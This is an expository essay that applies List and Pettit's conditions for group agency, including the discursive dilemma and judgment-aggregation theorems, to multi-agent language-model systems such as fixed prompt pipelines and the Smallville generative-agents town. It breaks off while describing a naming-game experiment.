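# Do Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems Qualify as Group Agents?

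## What makes a group an agent, and three questions to ask of a software system

A group agent is an organised collection of individuals that can hold goals and beliefs of its own, in addition to those of its members, and act on them. The usual examples are companies, courts, churches, trade unions and states. A collection that can't do this is an aggregate, and its behaviour is only the sum or by-product of what its members separately do. A market, for example, is an aggregate because the price of wheat rises when many people buy wheat, but the market has no goal that the higher price serves.

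Since the early 2020s, software developers have built systems in which several language models, or several copies of one model, divide up work, exchange messages, criticise drafts and vote. Some of these systems resemble small organisations, and their parts even have job titles. Whether such a system is a group agent depends on more than this resemblance. Philosophers had already worked out, with human groups in mind, what an organisation needs to count as an agent in its own right, and their conditions are specific enough to test a software system against.

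### What the software consists of

A language model is a program that takes in a text and produces a continuation of it. It does nothing between calls. To make a language-model agent, a developer runs the model in a loop. A surrounding program sends the model instructions and a task, and the model writes a next step, such as a command to run some tests. The program executes the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is finished or when the program reaches a limit. Most agents also have tools, such as a web search or a code editor, and some form of memory, usually notes that the program saves and later adds back to the text.

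A model's context is the text it receives at one call, and this text is its only source of information about the current situation. Training gives the model general knowledge, but not what another agent found a minute ago. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore have different information, and one gets the other's findings only when the software copies them into its context.

Developers often handle this with a shared store, a file, message pool or ledger outside any one agent's context that several agents read from and write to. A line in the store affects an agent only once it enters that agent's context, so two contradictory lines can remain in the store as long as no agent reads both.

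### What an agent has to be able to do

The account of group agency that most later work starts from comes from two philosophers, Christian List and Philip Pettit. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives its core as three conditions. An agent is an entity, in some environment, that

- has representational states, which encode its beliefs about how things are;
- has motivational states, which encode its desires or goals about how things should be;
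- can interact with its environment on the basis of both, so that it acts in pursuit of its goals in line with its beliefs.

In List's example, he believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The conditions don't specify what these states consist of. List thinks agency can run on biological hardware (as in animals), electronic hardware (as in robots), or social hardware (as in companies). He suggests that one could regard group agents as artificial intelligences with social hardware.

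If the three conditions are read loosely, things that aren't agents can meet them. A sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, and could be described as wanting light and tracking where it is. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, uses the sunflower to argue that an agent must also keep pursuing its goal when circumstances change in ways more significant than the angle of the sun. He calls this purposive flexibility. A very simple robot can have it. Suppose an engineer builds a robot that keeps the objects on a table upright. It scans for bottles and cups that have fallen over, and adapts its approach and grip to the size, shape, distance and direction of each. It has only one goal, and it sometimes fails because it misjudges a scene in bad light or knocks a cup off the table. It still counts as an agent, because it adjusts its actions to what it detects in order to achieve a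 fixed result.

Pettit then applies the same test to people. Some strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water, form a human chain and pull the child out. They have acted together, and each of them meant to. But the way the group is organised doesn't determine what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the sand, or if they had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. One could only guess which plan such helpful individuals would have come up with. A company, by contrast, has procedures for making plans, "a plan, as it were, for making plans", and these fix, at least roughly, how it would respond to situations that have not come up. List makes the same distinction. Workers who strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good act jointly, but the individuals remain the agents.

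An organised group can meet the conditions through ordinary procedures. A promotions committee has a brief, which serves as its goal. It reaches findings, such as that a candidate has enough experience, and records them in its minutes. An officer then acts on the findings by sending the appropriate letter. The committee's belief about the candidate need not be the belief of any particular member, and the members may disagree bitterly about it. List says explicitly that disagreement within a group does not count against its agency.

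List argues that a sentence like "the company wants higher profits" can be more than shorthand for a statement about the company's managers, because ascribing agency to groups helps explain what they do. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational pursuers of profit, and some theorists of international relations treat states in a similar way. If social scientists cannot explain a collective's behaviour without ascribing agency to it, they have a provisional reason to think that it really is an agent, just as physicists have a provisional reason to believe in gravity. This argument is harder to apply to software. An engineer can read every message that passed between the agents and can often account for the output step by step without mentioning a goal of the whole system. That may reflect only how complete the records are, rather than a lack of agency in the system. Still,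 it is a reason to look for agency in the system's inner organisation rather than rely on the convenience of describing it as an agent.

### Where majority voting breaks down

The condition about beliefs is harder to meet than it seems. The obvious way to form a group's beliefs is by majority vote on each question, but this can fail even when every member reasons perfectly.

Suppose three language-model agents review a software update. They have to judge whether it passes its tests (p), whether it is secure (q), and whether the team should release it (r). All three agree that the team should release the update if and only if it passes its tests and is secure.

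| | Passes its tests (p) | Is secure (q) | Should go out (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each row except the last is consistent with the policy. The group holds, by two votes to one in each case, that the update passes its tests, that it is secure, and that it should not go out. A deployment script that reads the third column will hold the update back, while a script that drafts a customer notice from the first two columns will describe the update as tested and secure. The system has no coherent view to act on, even though no agent has made a mistake.

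This is the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another even though every voter is consistent. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges. A court should find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, but a majority of judges can accept each point while a majority also votes against liability. This happens because the majority for p and the majority for q consist of different people. Only those in both majorities will vote for r, and there may be too few of them to form a majority. In the release example, only agent A is in both.

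A better voting rule would be the natural remedy, and List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that a large class of rules cannot supply it. Their theorem concerns any group of two or more members who judge at least two independent propositions, the conjunction of those propositions, and the negation of that conjunction. (In the release example r plays the part of the conjunction.) An aggregation rule takes the members' judgments as input and returns the judgments of the group. List and Pettit show that no such rule can satisfy all of the following:

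- Universal domain. The rule works for every possible combination of individual judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
- Collective rationality. The group's judgments are rational too. They are complete, so that for every proposition the group accepts either it or its negation; consistent, so that the group never accepts both; and deductively closed, so that the group accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts.
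- Anonymity. If the members swap their sets of judgments among themselves, the result stays the same.
- Systematicity. The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what the members judge about that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

The release table contains nearly the whole proof. A rule that satisfies anonymity and systematicity can respond only to the number of agents that accept a proposition, because it must ignore who they are and what the proposition is about. In the table, two agents accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not r", so the rule must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, the group is committed to both r and "not r", because p and q together entail r. If it accepts none, completeness requires the group to accept r, because it has not accepted "not r". But r entails p, which the group has not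 accepted either. Either way, the group is irrational. List and Pettit extend the argument to every odd number of members. For even numbers, they construct a case in which r and "not r" have equally many supporters, so the rule must accept both or neither.

Changing the threshold does not help, because the theorem applies to a two-thirds rule and a rule of unanimity as well as to simple majority. Of the four requirements, systematicity is the easiest to doubt, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. The theorem also does not show how often these rules fail. It shows only that each rule fails for some combination of judgments, and many combinations are harmless. List proved that majority voting among an odd number of members is safe whenever the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other.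 The group's judgments are then those of the member in the middle. A, B and C cannot be lined up this way, because the votes on p and q put A in the middle and the vote on r puts A at one end. Whether language-model agents tend to produce harmless combinations is an empirical question.

### Ways out and what they cost

The four requirements cannot all be met at once, so a group that wants coherent judgments has to give up one of them. List and Pettit go through the options.

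The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity. The members vote only on p and q, and the group derives r from the result. In the example, a majority accepts each premise, so the update goes out, and the three collective judgments are consistent. But two of the three agents would have held the update back, each for a coherent reason. The procedure can even overrule a unanimous group. List and Pettit describe an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Three workers vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would be effective and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects exactly one premise and therefore opposes the sacrifice, but each premise wins two votes to one, so the procedure approves it.

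Someone must also choose which propositions to treat as premises, since logic doesn't determine the choice and requires only that the premises be independent of one another. For example, a reviewer who is certain that an update is unfit for release could reasonably start from that conclusion and infer that one of the reassuring findings must be wrong. Members of a human group can dispute the choice of premises, but in software a developer usually makes it in a few lines of code, which influences every later decision without appearing in any vote count.

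Pettit's preferred illustration is a straw vote followed by correction. The members vote on each issue as it comes up, but treat the result as provisional until they have compared it with their earlier votes. If it fits, they adopt it. If it does not, they identify the smallest set of conflicting votes and give up at least one of them. A, B and C would adopt p, adopt q, and then find that their vote against r conflicts with the other two taken together. They could then release the update after all, or withdraw either the finding that it passes its tests or the finding that it is secure. Pettit allows many variants. For example, a separate committee might do the checking, or might draw up the consistent packages and let the members choose among them.

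Whichever repair they choose, the group ends up with a judgment that a majority of its members rejected, and the votes do not determine which judgment that will be. The members have to discuss the choice, and Pettit says that if nobody gives way, they have failed as a purported group and may have to dissolve. Something similar happens in a software system when the agents argue until the program reaches its limit on rounds and a default takes effect.

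Two other solutions are cruder. A group can drop anonymity and let one member's judgments count as the group's. The group is then consistent if that member is, but this raises the suspicion that there is only one agent present and that the others are its instruments. (Pettit treats such a spokesperson as the simplest case of a voice that speaks for a group, and a voice the members construct by procedure as the usual case.) Or the group can drop completeness and accept only what an unusually large majority supports. List shows that, with k questions, consistency is certain if every accepted judgment needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. In the release example k is three, so a judgment needs more than two thirds of the votes, which among three agents means all of them. A, B and C don't agree unanimously on any of the three questions, so the group would hold no view about the update. A group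 that can judge only when nearly everyone agrees will not get much done.

### Feedback on the group's own judgments

A good rule can make a group's decisions consistent within a single meeting, but a group with purposes has to make decisions over many meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, each after a majority vote. In September it has to say whether it will cut spending elsewhere. The members may have considered each question separately and sensibly, but the party must now either respect its earlier answers or revise them.

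Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, concludes that any group that avows purposes will sooner or later meet the discursive dilemma, and that it must resolve it by imposing the discipline of reason on the collective as a whole, not just on each member. The straw vote shows that this requires three things: a record of what the group has already judged, a way to compare the new judgment with that record, and a way for the result to change what the group holds. One may call this system-level feedback, meaning information about its own earlier judgments that lets a system notice and correct conflicts among them. On Pettit's account, a group comes to have a mind of its own through this kind of correction. Without it, a group that lives by majority vote can lock itself into attitudes that no agent could follow, and it will not respond to the problems they cause.

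The idea also gives a fairly exact sense to the phrase "over and above its members". As long as the group's view on each question is just the majority view, a poll on that question will show it. Once correction is in place, such a poll is no longer enough, because the group's view on r depends on what it has already accepted about p and q. In extreme cases, as List notes, the group's view may be one that no member holds, as with the electrocution guard. The group's judgments still depend entirely on what the members think and do across all the questions taken together.

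Feedback is clearly not sufficient for agency. A database that refuses contradictory entries has feedback of a sort, but it pursues no goals. Feedback is also not necessary for consistent output, since a single member with full authority can provide that too, and a premise-based rule can provide it for one set of questions. But feedback lets the group itself catch its mistakes over time, including those that nobody foresaw when the rule was written. For a system that accumulates findings over a long task, this ability seems to matter most.

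Pettit adds that human beings form a group agent only if they knowingly go along with the roles it requires of them, even if they do so unwillingly or for lack of a decent alternative. It is doubtful that language-model agents knowingly go along with their roles. But Pettit bases this condition on what human members are like and does not apply it to agents in general. He grants that a hive of bees pursues discernible goals as a single agent would, although the bees contribute more or less mechanically. List's three conditions do not mention acquiescence, so a system whose parts simply carry out their instructions could still satisfy them.

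### Three questions

Computer scientists studied systems of many interacting programs long before language models. List remarked in 2021 that their literature typically dealt with how multiple agents interact, and less with whether intentional agency emerges at the level of the whole system. Nearly all multi-agent systems built from language models came after his remark.

The conditions translate fairly easily into questions about such systems. Does the system hold a goal (motivation)? Does it integrate beliefs, combining the information held by its separate parts into one consistent stock that it acts on (representation)? Does it decide through a procedure, a rule or process that turns the outputs of the parts into a decision of the whole (the capacity to act on both)? Real systems will often fall between yes and no, so each question needs a middle answer.

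| Question | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system hold a goal? | A goal recorded or realised in the whole guides the parts, and the system changes its steps to reach that goal when circumstances change | Altering the common goal alters the result, but the system follows one fixed route, or some parts work without regard to the goal | Only the parts have goals, and the behaviour of the whole is a by-product of them |
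| Does it integrate beliefs? | Information from separate parts enters one stock, and system-level feedback exposes conflicts, which the system corrects before it acts | The system combines information from separate parts and acts on it, but some conflicts stand because nothing checks for them | Information stays in separate contexts, or moves from part to part without combination |
| Does it decide through a procedure? | A rule or process turns the outputs of several parts into one decision, and that decision governs what the system does next | A rule exists, but one part's output settles the result whatever the others produce, or later steps can ignore the decision | Each part acts on its own output, and any overall "decision" is an observer's tally |

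These standards concern how a system works inside. List rejects a purely behavioural definition of collective agency. He holds that an observer's success in interpreting something as an agent is good evidence that it meets the conditions for agency, but only evidence. Software suits this stricter approach unusually well, because a developer can change one sentence of a multi-agent system's instructions and run it again in an afternoon, whereas nobody can rerun a company with one sentence of its charter changed. The developer must repeat each version enough times to separate the effect of the change from the variation that language models show between identical runs.

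We can test whether a goal belongs to the system by changing it in one place and leaving everything else alone. Suppose the release team works from a shared file that sets the aim of shipping only secure updates, and the developer changes the aim to shipping by Friday whatever the scan finds. If the agents' work changes to match, the file holds a goal of the system. If it doesn't, and the developer has to rewrite the instructions of A, B and C one by one, the goals belonged to the agents. The case is harder when every agent has the same sentence in its instructions. It then seems right to ask where the sentence comes from. If the software copies it from one record into every context, changing that record changes the aim of the whole system, and the goal is the system's. If someone wrote three instructions that happen to agree, the agents merely share a goal, like the strangers on the beach.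 A system may also have a goal that isn't recorded anywhere, and then the evidence has to be that the system as a whole keeps reaching the same end from different starting points.

That first alteration shows only that a goal guides the parts. To qualify fully, the system must also be flexible, which we can check by blocking its usual route, for example by removing the tool that runs the tests. A flexible system will look for another way to establish p, or will hold the release until it has one. A system that ships the update anyway has a goal only in the weaker sense.

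Testing belief integration takes an experiment in two stages. First, the developer splits the evidence so that one agent sees the test log, another sees the security scan, and no agent's context contains both at the outset. If changing either document changes the decision about release, the system is combining information from separate agents. If only one document affects the decision, the system has passed information along without integrating it. In the second stage, the developer plants a conflict. After the system has recorded that the update passes its tests, she lets a later run of the tests fail. The system passes this stage if something compares the new result with the old entry and changes one of them before the system acts. Finding no contradictions in past runs would not be enough, because agents that agree by luck or because they are alike will produce consistent records without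 any checking until their first real disagreement.

The release example shows how to test for a decision procedure. If all nine answers from A, B and C stay the same but the rule changes from a majority vote on r to a vote on the premises, the decision changes from holding the update to releasing it. The procedure therefore contributes something that the members do not. We can also keep the rule and change one agent's answers. If the decision responds to changes in A's answers but never to changes in B's or C's, then A is deciding and the other two are at most advisers. The result must also determine what the system does. A researcher who collects the answers and reports that two of the three agents opposed release has only conducted a poll. The result becomes a decision of the system when the update is held because of it and agent A, which voted to ship, is bound by it too.

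## Fixed prompt pipelines

The simplest way to combine several model calls is to run them in sequence. A programmer chooses the calls and their order in advance and writes a prompt (the instructions for one call) for each. When the program runs, it pastes each call's output into the next call's input. This design is a useful lower bound because nothing in it resembles a committee. If a fixed pipeline qualified as a group agent, nearly every multi-agent system would too.

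### From prompt chaining to workflows

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai 2021) introduced the technique as "chaining". In its main example, the task is to turn blunt feedback on a talk into a friendly and useful review. The speaker puts too much text on his slides, wanders from topic to topic and doesn't engage his audience. Given the whole task in one prompt, the model wrote a mostly impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for some of the problems. The chain breaks the task into three steps. The first call splits the feedback into a list of problems. The program then asks for suggestions on each problem in a separate call, so that the ideas about crowded slides don't influence the ideas about structure. A final call combines the problems and suggestions into one friendly paragraph.

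Every call goes to the same model, so any improvement has to come from how the calls are arranged. In a study with 20 participants, people got better results with the chain than with a plain text box about 82% of the time. Part of the gain may have come from the participants themselves, because they could correct intermediate results before the next call used them. Wu and colleagues borrowed the idea of chaining from crowdsourcing, where a requester splits a job into small pieces for workers who never need to meet. A known weakness of such sequences is that an early mistake can spoil every later stage, and their interface addressed this by letting a human user catch mistakes along the way.

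A guide for developers from December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, gives systems of this kind a name and separates them from another kind. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths". In an agent, the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. The guide's workflows include more than straight lines:

- A gate is a check in ordinary code between two calls. For example, the program may confirm that an outline meets certain criteria before the next call turns it into a document.
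- Routing adds branches. One call classifies the input, and the program picks the next prompt accordingly, so that a refund request and a technical question go down different paths.
- In an evaluator–optimizer loop, one call writes a draft and another criticises it, and the program repeats the pair until the draft passes or the attempts run out.
- Several calls can also work in parallel, with code that joins their outputs or counts their votes.

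Software frameworks offer these patterns ready-made. Spring AI's *Building Effective Agents*, documentation for a Java framework, adopts Anthropic's distinction and starts with the chain. A chain is little more than a list of prompts and a loop that feeds each answer into the next prompt. Anthropic advises developers to begin without a framework because many patterns take only a few lines of code. Even in an elaborate pipeline, the programmer sets every branch, threshold and retry limit before the run begins.

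### A contradiction in the release pipeline

Suppose a developer rebuilds the release team as a pipeline. A test call reads the test log and writes a test report. A security call reads that report and the output of a security scan, then writes a security report. A release call reads both reports and writes a release note, and a script publishes the update if the note contains an approval.

The test log shows no failures, so the test report lists the update as passing all its tests. But the scan includes a second run of the login test, which fails, and this failure is listed in the security report. The release call now has two incompatible statements in its context. It may hold the update based on the newer statement, approve it based on the older one, or blend the two into something like "all tests pass, with a minor login issue under investigation".

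A capable model might well do better and write that the reports conflict and that somebody should rerun the tests. But the program has no instruction to act on such a sentence. It treats the sentence as part of the release note, the script searches the note for an approval, and the run ends. The test report still lists the update as passing, and any customer notice based on it will repeat that claim.

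A gate can catch this if the programmer foresaw it. She could have it compare the test results in the two reports and halt the run when they differ, but she would need another check for each other kind of conflict. An evaluator loop is more general, since the evaluating call can check for any disagreement between the note and the reports. But the loop only rewrites the note, so if the mistake is in the test report, it may revise the note until it matches the incorrect report.

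The pipeline combines information, since a change in either the log or the scan can change the release note, although no call started with both documents. It fails the second stage of the test because the planted conflict survives, so it partly meets the belief integration condition. In a stricter chain, the release call reads only the security report. If the security call leaves the test result out of that report, the log has no influence on the release, and the condition is not met.

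### Where the goal is

In the peer-review chain, the first step lists Alex's problems, the next suggests improvements, and the last writes a friendly paragraph that covers them all. None of the prompts contains the aim of helping Alex give better talks. The templates are deliberately general, and the one for suggestions will accept almost any input. The aim that connects the steps belongs to the person who arranged them. To make the chain decide whether Alex should speak at a conference instead, she would have to rewrite the prompts one by one. The chain therefore doesn't meet the standard for goals.

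A developer can put the goal into the system by storing it once and having the program copy it into every prompt, so that one edit redirects all the calls. But if she then removes the tool that runs the tests, the test call receives an empty log and writes a report on it, and the security call starts on schedule. A gate would stop the run at that point, which is safer, but the pipeline still wouldn't look for another way to check whether the update works. The goal condition is therefore partly met at best.

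There is a more formal reason to place the flexibility with the developer. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes that an agent is something that would adapt its behaviour if suitably informed that its actions had different consequences. A finished thermostat fails this test, because it carries on as before when someone changes the heater. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because designers who knew about the new heater would have built a different thermostat. The same seems true of the release pipeline. If its updates began to go to hospitals rather than to volunteer testers, the developer would add steps, but the pipeline would not. (The comparison is a little unfair to the pipeline, since a call that finds the word "hospital" in its context may write a more careful report. The route stays the same even so.)

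The fact that a designer chose the goal does not itself count against a pipeline's being an agent. List compares designers to parents, who help shape a person but are not the agents of what he does as an adult. But he applies this comparison to systems above some threshold of autonomy, and allows that weaker ones might be best viewed as advanced tools. His examples of systems with limited capacity include pre-programmed factory robots, and a fixed pipeline seems to belong with them.

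### Whether a fixed order is a decision procedure

Taking questions in a fixed order can be a good procedure. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, List (2002) describes one for a single agent or a group. The decision-maker considers connected propositions one at a time and has an initial disposition on each, the verdict it would give on that proposition alone. If the propositions it has already accepted logically settle the new one, it accepts what they imply, even against its disposition. Otherwise, it follows its disposition. List calls this rule priority to the past. The outcome is always consistent, because the decision-maker never accepts a proposition that conflicts with those it has already accepted. He also mentions the reverse, priority to the present, which keeps the new verdict and revises the old ones to fit.

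Consider three calls that, asked separately, would answer that the update passes its tests, that it is secure, and that it should not go out. These are the majority verdicts from the release table, and the release policy is the same. Under priority to the past, the result depends on the order of the questions:

| Order of questions | First two verdicts | Verdict that these force |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, security, release | Passes; is secure | Release it |
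| Release, tests, security | Hold it; passes | It is not secure |
| Release, security, tests | Hold it; is secure | It fails its tests |

The members' dispositions are the same in each row, so whoever sets the order can steer the outcome. In a pipeline, that is the programmer. This isn't a good reason to disqualify the procedure, since courts that follow precedent work in much the same way. List proves that no priority-to-the-past process for groups can rule out order effects if it accepts every combination of rational views, treats the members equally and settles every question.

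A plain pipeline runs its calls in a set order but has no rule for resolving conflicts between their outputs. The release call can receive two favourable reports and still output "hold". The pipeline doesn't require that answer to follow from the reports, or revise the reports to fit it. The answer takes effect only because it comes last. The pipeline therefore partly meets the condition. It has a process, and the script acts on the result, but one call can settle that result whatever the others produce.

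This is the easiest gap to close. The developer can have the program derive the release decision from the two reports and use the last call only to write it up. Or she can use a vote, as in an Anthropic example that uses several prompts to review the same code for vulnerabilities. Such a pipeline fully meets the third condition, at least for that decision. But a procedure by itself proves little about agency, and List says that assigning attitudes to a group this way, as his own model does, requires no metaphysical assumptions about group minds.

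### Company routines and thermostats

The best argument for calling a pipeline a group agent compares it to a company, where much of the work is just as mechanical. A clerk matches an invoice to an order, a manager approves it, and the accounts department releases the money. None of them needs to think about the company's aims, and the person who releases the money may know nothing about what was bought. Yet everyone agrees that the company paid the bill. If a fixed sequence of limited contributions can count as an act of the company, it seems arbitrary to deny that a fixed sequence of model calls can count as an act of the pipeline.

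Some views of agency also require little machinery. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, if this is done conservatively. He held that a thermostat can have exactly three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. A pipeline that drafts, evaluates and redrafts has a much wider range of states than a thermostat.

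The comparison with a thermostat is weaker support for ascribing beliefs to a pipeline than it first appears. A thermostat measures the room again after the heater has run, whereas a plain chain never checks the effects of its actions. A pipeline needs an evaluator loop to have comparable feedback. McCarthy's reason for ascribing beliefs is also practical. Doing so helps us understand, predict or repair a machine, and he thought it most useful when we know little about the machine's inner workings. We know little about what happens inside each model call, but the calls are joined by a page of code, and ascribing beliefs to the pipeline as a whole adds very little to what we learn by reading that page.

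The comparison with companies fails for a different reason. A company can judge its payment routine and change it. If it discovers that it has paid some suppliers twice, it can recover the money and add a check, because its own records show the error and some part of it has the authority to respond. Pettit's plan for making plans provides this ability. A payment routine that belonged to no company and that nobody could alter would be a poor candidate for an agent. A pipeline is in the same position, because even if it detects that it has paid a supplier twice, that finding does not change how it runs the next time.

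The developer will probably notice the problem and fix the code, but then the thing that revises its routine is the developer together with the pipeline, or the firm that employs her. The firm may well be a group agent, with the pipeline as one of its routines. Real companies also leave bad routines in place for years, but they have a way to revise them. A fixed pipeline has none, so it isn't a group agent, even if it partly meets the goal and belief conditions and has a proper rule for its decisions.

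### What would change the verdict

Persistent memory is the obvious addition, though it helps the least on its own. If the pipeline saves its reports, the next run can read that an earlier version failed the login test, but the system still has no way to correct that record.

A step that can reopen earlier ones matters more. Suppose the release call can return "the reports disagree about the login test", and the program responds by running the tests again, replacing the faulty report and repeating whatever depended on it. The planted conflict is then resolved before publication, and the system meets the belief integration requirement within the run. If the system also has memory, it can correct findings from previous runs, which is the system-level feedback that a group with purposes needs over time. The developer still has to limit the number of reopenings, because two calls with conflicting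 outputs could otherwise keep the program running forever. She also has to decide what happens at the limit, where halting is safer than accepting the last note.

The remaining addition, the ability to choose the next step, bears on the goal condition. If the test tool is missing, a system with this ability might still pursue a secure release by inspecting the code directly or asking for a different tool. If it also had a single record of the goal, it could meet the goal condition in full. A later guide, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, distinguishes agents from workflows by this sort of adaptation to intermediate results, so a pipeline that gained it would no longer be a fixed pipeline. Developers often have good reasons not to add it, since they choose workflows for their predictability. And if one call makes all the choices, it is doubtful that the group pursues the goal. The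 system may then contain a single agent that uses the other calls as tools.

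## Simulated towns of generative agents

Unlike the parts of a fixed pipeline, which can't choose a different route, the characters in a simulated town choose where to go and whom to talk to. The programmer supplies the place and the cast. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built such a town for 25 characters. The town, called Smallville, looks like the computer game The Sims and has houses, a café, a bar, a park, a college dorm and shops.

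All 25 characters run on the same language model, an early version of ChatGPT. They differ at the start because each has its own one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, runs the pharmacy, loves his family, and knows of two neighbours he has never met. The program splits each description into phrases and stores each phrase as a memory.

Park and colleagues warn that when they write of a character going somewhere, they are using shorthand and not implying genuine agency. They compare the characters to animated Disney figures. The town might still be a group agent even if its characters are not agents, since the parts of a group agent may contribute quite mechanically, as Pettit's bees do.

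### How a character gets through a day

Each character has a memory stream, a dated list of what it has done, noticed and concluded, in plain sentences. The list soon grows too long for the model's context, so the program has to select the entries that matter at a given moment. It scores every memory on three things:

- Recency. The value falls by half a percent for each game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. After a day, about 89% is left.
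- Importance. When the program stores a memory, it asks the model to rate it from 1 to 10. Cleaning the room gets a 2, and asking a crush out on a date gets an 8.
- Relevance. The program turns the memory and the current situation into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measures how closely the two point in the same direction.

It rescales each value to lie between 0 and 1, adds the three with equal weight, and fills the prompt with the highest-scoring memories that fit.

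Someone asks Klaus, a student, which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. If his memory holds only raw observations, he picks the dorm neighbour he passes most often, although the two have never really talked. Reflection adds more general conclusions to his memory. Once the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day, the program gives the model the latest 100 memories and prompts it for questions that can be answered from them. The program then retrieves memories for each question, prompts the model for conclusions, and stores them in the same stream as the observations. With these conclusions in memory, Klaus picks Maria, who shares his interest in research.

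The last component is planning. Without it, Klaus eats lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1:00. The program prompts the model to outline the day in five to eight parts, then breaks each part into hours, and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. As the day goes on, it adds what the character can see to the memory stream and prompts the model to choose between continuing the plan and reacting. If the character reacts, the program rewrites the rest of the plan. For example, when a user set Isabella's stove on fire, she turned it off and made her breakfast again.

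A character built this way comes fairly close to meeting List's three conditions for an agent. It has a record of how things are and plans for how they should go, and it acts on both. One hundred people ranked interview answers by believability, and they placed the full design above versions without reflection, planning or memory, and above answers that human workers had written in the characters' voices. But these rankings concern single characters, and a town of 25 agents could still be an aggregate rather than a group agent.

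### How news and acquaintance spread

Before the run, the researchers gave two characters a piece of news each. Sam Moore was standing for mayor, and Isabella Rodriguez wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from five to seven. The simulation then ran for two game days without intervention. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed all 25 characters. When a character claimed to have heard the news, they checked its memory stream to make sure it had not made this up.

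| | At the start | After two game days |
|---|---|---|
| Characters who knew of Sam's candidacy | 1 | 8 |
| Characters who knew of Isabella's party | 1 | 13 |
| Share of possible pairs who knew of each other | 0.167 | 0.74 |

Twenty-five characters form 300 possible pairs, so the last row means that the network of acquaintance grew from about 50 pairs to about 222.

Isabella invited guests as she met them, collected materials and decorated the café. Her friend Maria helped, and asked Klaus to come. Five of the twelve invited characters came. When the researchers interviewed the other seven, three said they had other commitments, including a painter who was busy with his upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested, but they had not included the party in their plans for the day.

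### Whose party it was

This coordination is impressive, since in an ordinary game somebody would have had to script each guest. But the goal was Isabella's, and the researchers put the intention only in her memory. If they had put it in Sam's instead, it would have been Sam's party, and if they had deleted it, there is no reason to think the town would have arranged one. When more than half of the invited guests stayed away, nothing in Smallville registered this as a failure. Isabella and Maria did act together when they decorated the café, but in the same way as the strangers on the beach.

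Characters also changed one another's aims. Isabella heard many suggestions for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and rarely said no. She later claimed to be very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the training that makes chatbots polite had made the characters too agreeable. The characters influenced one another individually, but this produced no aim that belonged to all of them.

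A party in a café isn't the act of a human town either, so this standard might seem too high. But "town" can mean either a population or a municipality, which has a council, a budget and meeting minutes. Only the municipality is a plausible group agent, and Smallville simulates the population. It has a candidate for mayor, but Park and colleagues don't describe a ballot, a vote count or an office for the winner to fill.

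Smallville doesn't form group beliefs either. Thirteen characters knew about the party, but each stored that knowledge in its own memory stream. When Sam tells Tom that he is running, a sentence is added to Tom's stream, and nothing combines it with what others know. Conflicts can therefore last indefinitely. In one of the paper's sample conversations, Tom tells Isabella that Sam is out of touch with the community. In another, he tells John that Sam has been working hard in it. In a third, John reports that he, Yuriko and Tom have all agreed to vote for Sam. (The samples may come from different runs.) Smallville has no mechanism for detecting such conflicts. Even a single character can miss a conflict among its own beliefs. Tom remembered that he was to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but couldn't say whether there was going to be a party.

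Smallville does have one record of the whole town. The game server tracks where the characters are, what they are doing and which objects they are using, and it sends each character the part within its field of view. But this record covers what has happened and contains nothing about what the town should do in response. The server gives the characters a common physical world, which the traders in a wheat market also have.

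So Smallville meets none of the three conditions. The goals belong to the individual characters, the characters pass information to one another without combining it, and each acts on its own plan.

### Adding rules to a town

Rules alone would not change this. The shops in Smallville close at around five, but a few characters occasionally walked in later because nothing in their contexts indicated that the shops were shut. Park and colleagues suggest adding such norms to the description of each place. This would improve the characters' behaviour, but the norms would still come from the designers.

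Suppose instead that a programmer gives Smallville a council. Every evening the characters vote on the café's closing time. The program counts the votes, writes the result into a charter, copies the charter into every character's context before the next day's planning, and locks the café at the chosen hour. The result binds even characters who opposed it or never heard of the vote, so the council has a decision procedure. If the charter also states an aim, such as quiet streets after ten, the aim would belong to the town, because one edit to the charter would redirect all 25 characters' plans. The council would still have to notice when a vote on closing times contradicts an earlier vote on noise.

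Later simulations have increased the number of agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, mention studies of cultural evolution with hundreds or thousands of agents, simulated societies with up to hundreds of thousands, and frameworks for modelling millions or billions. Their own experiments test the effect of group size itself.

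### Conventions that the members did not prefer

Flint and colleagues use a naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise. At each step, the program picks two agents at random from a population, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five encounters and is instructed to maximise its own points. The prompt includes no information about the population or how the program chooses partners.

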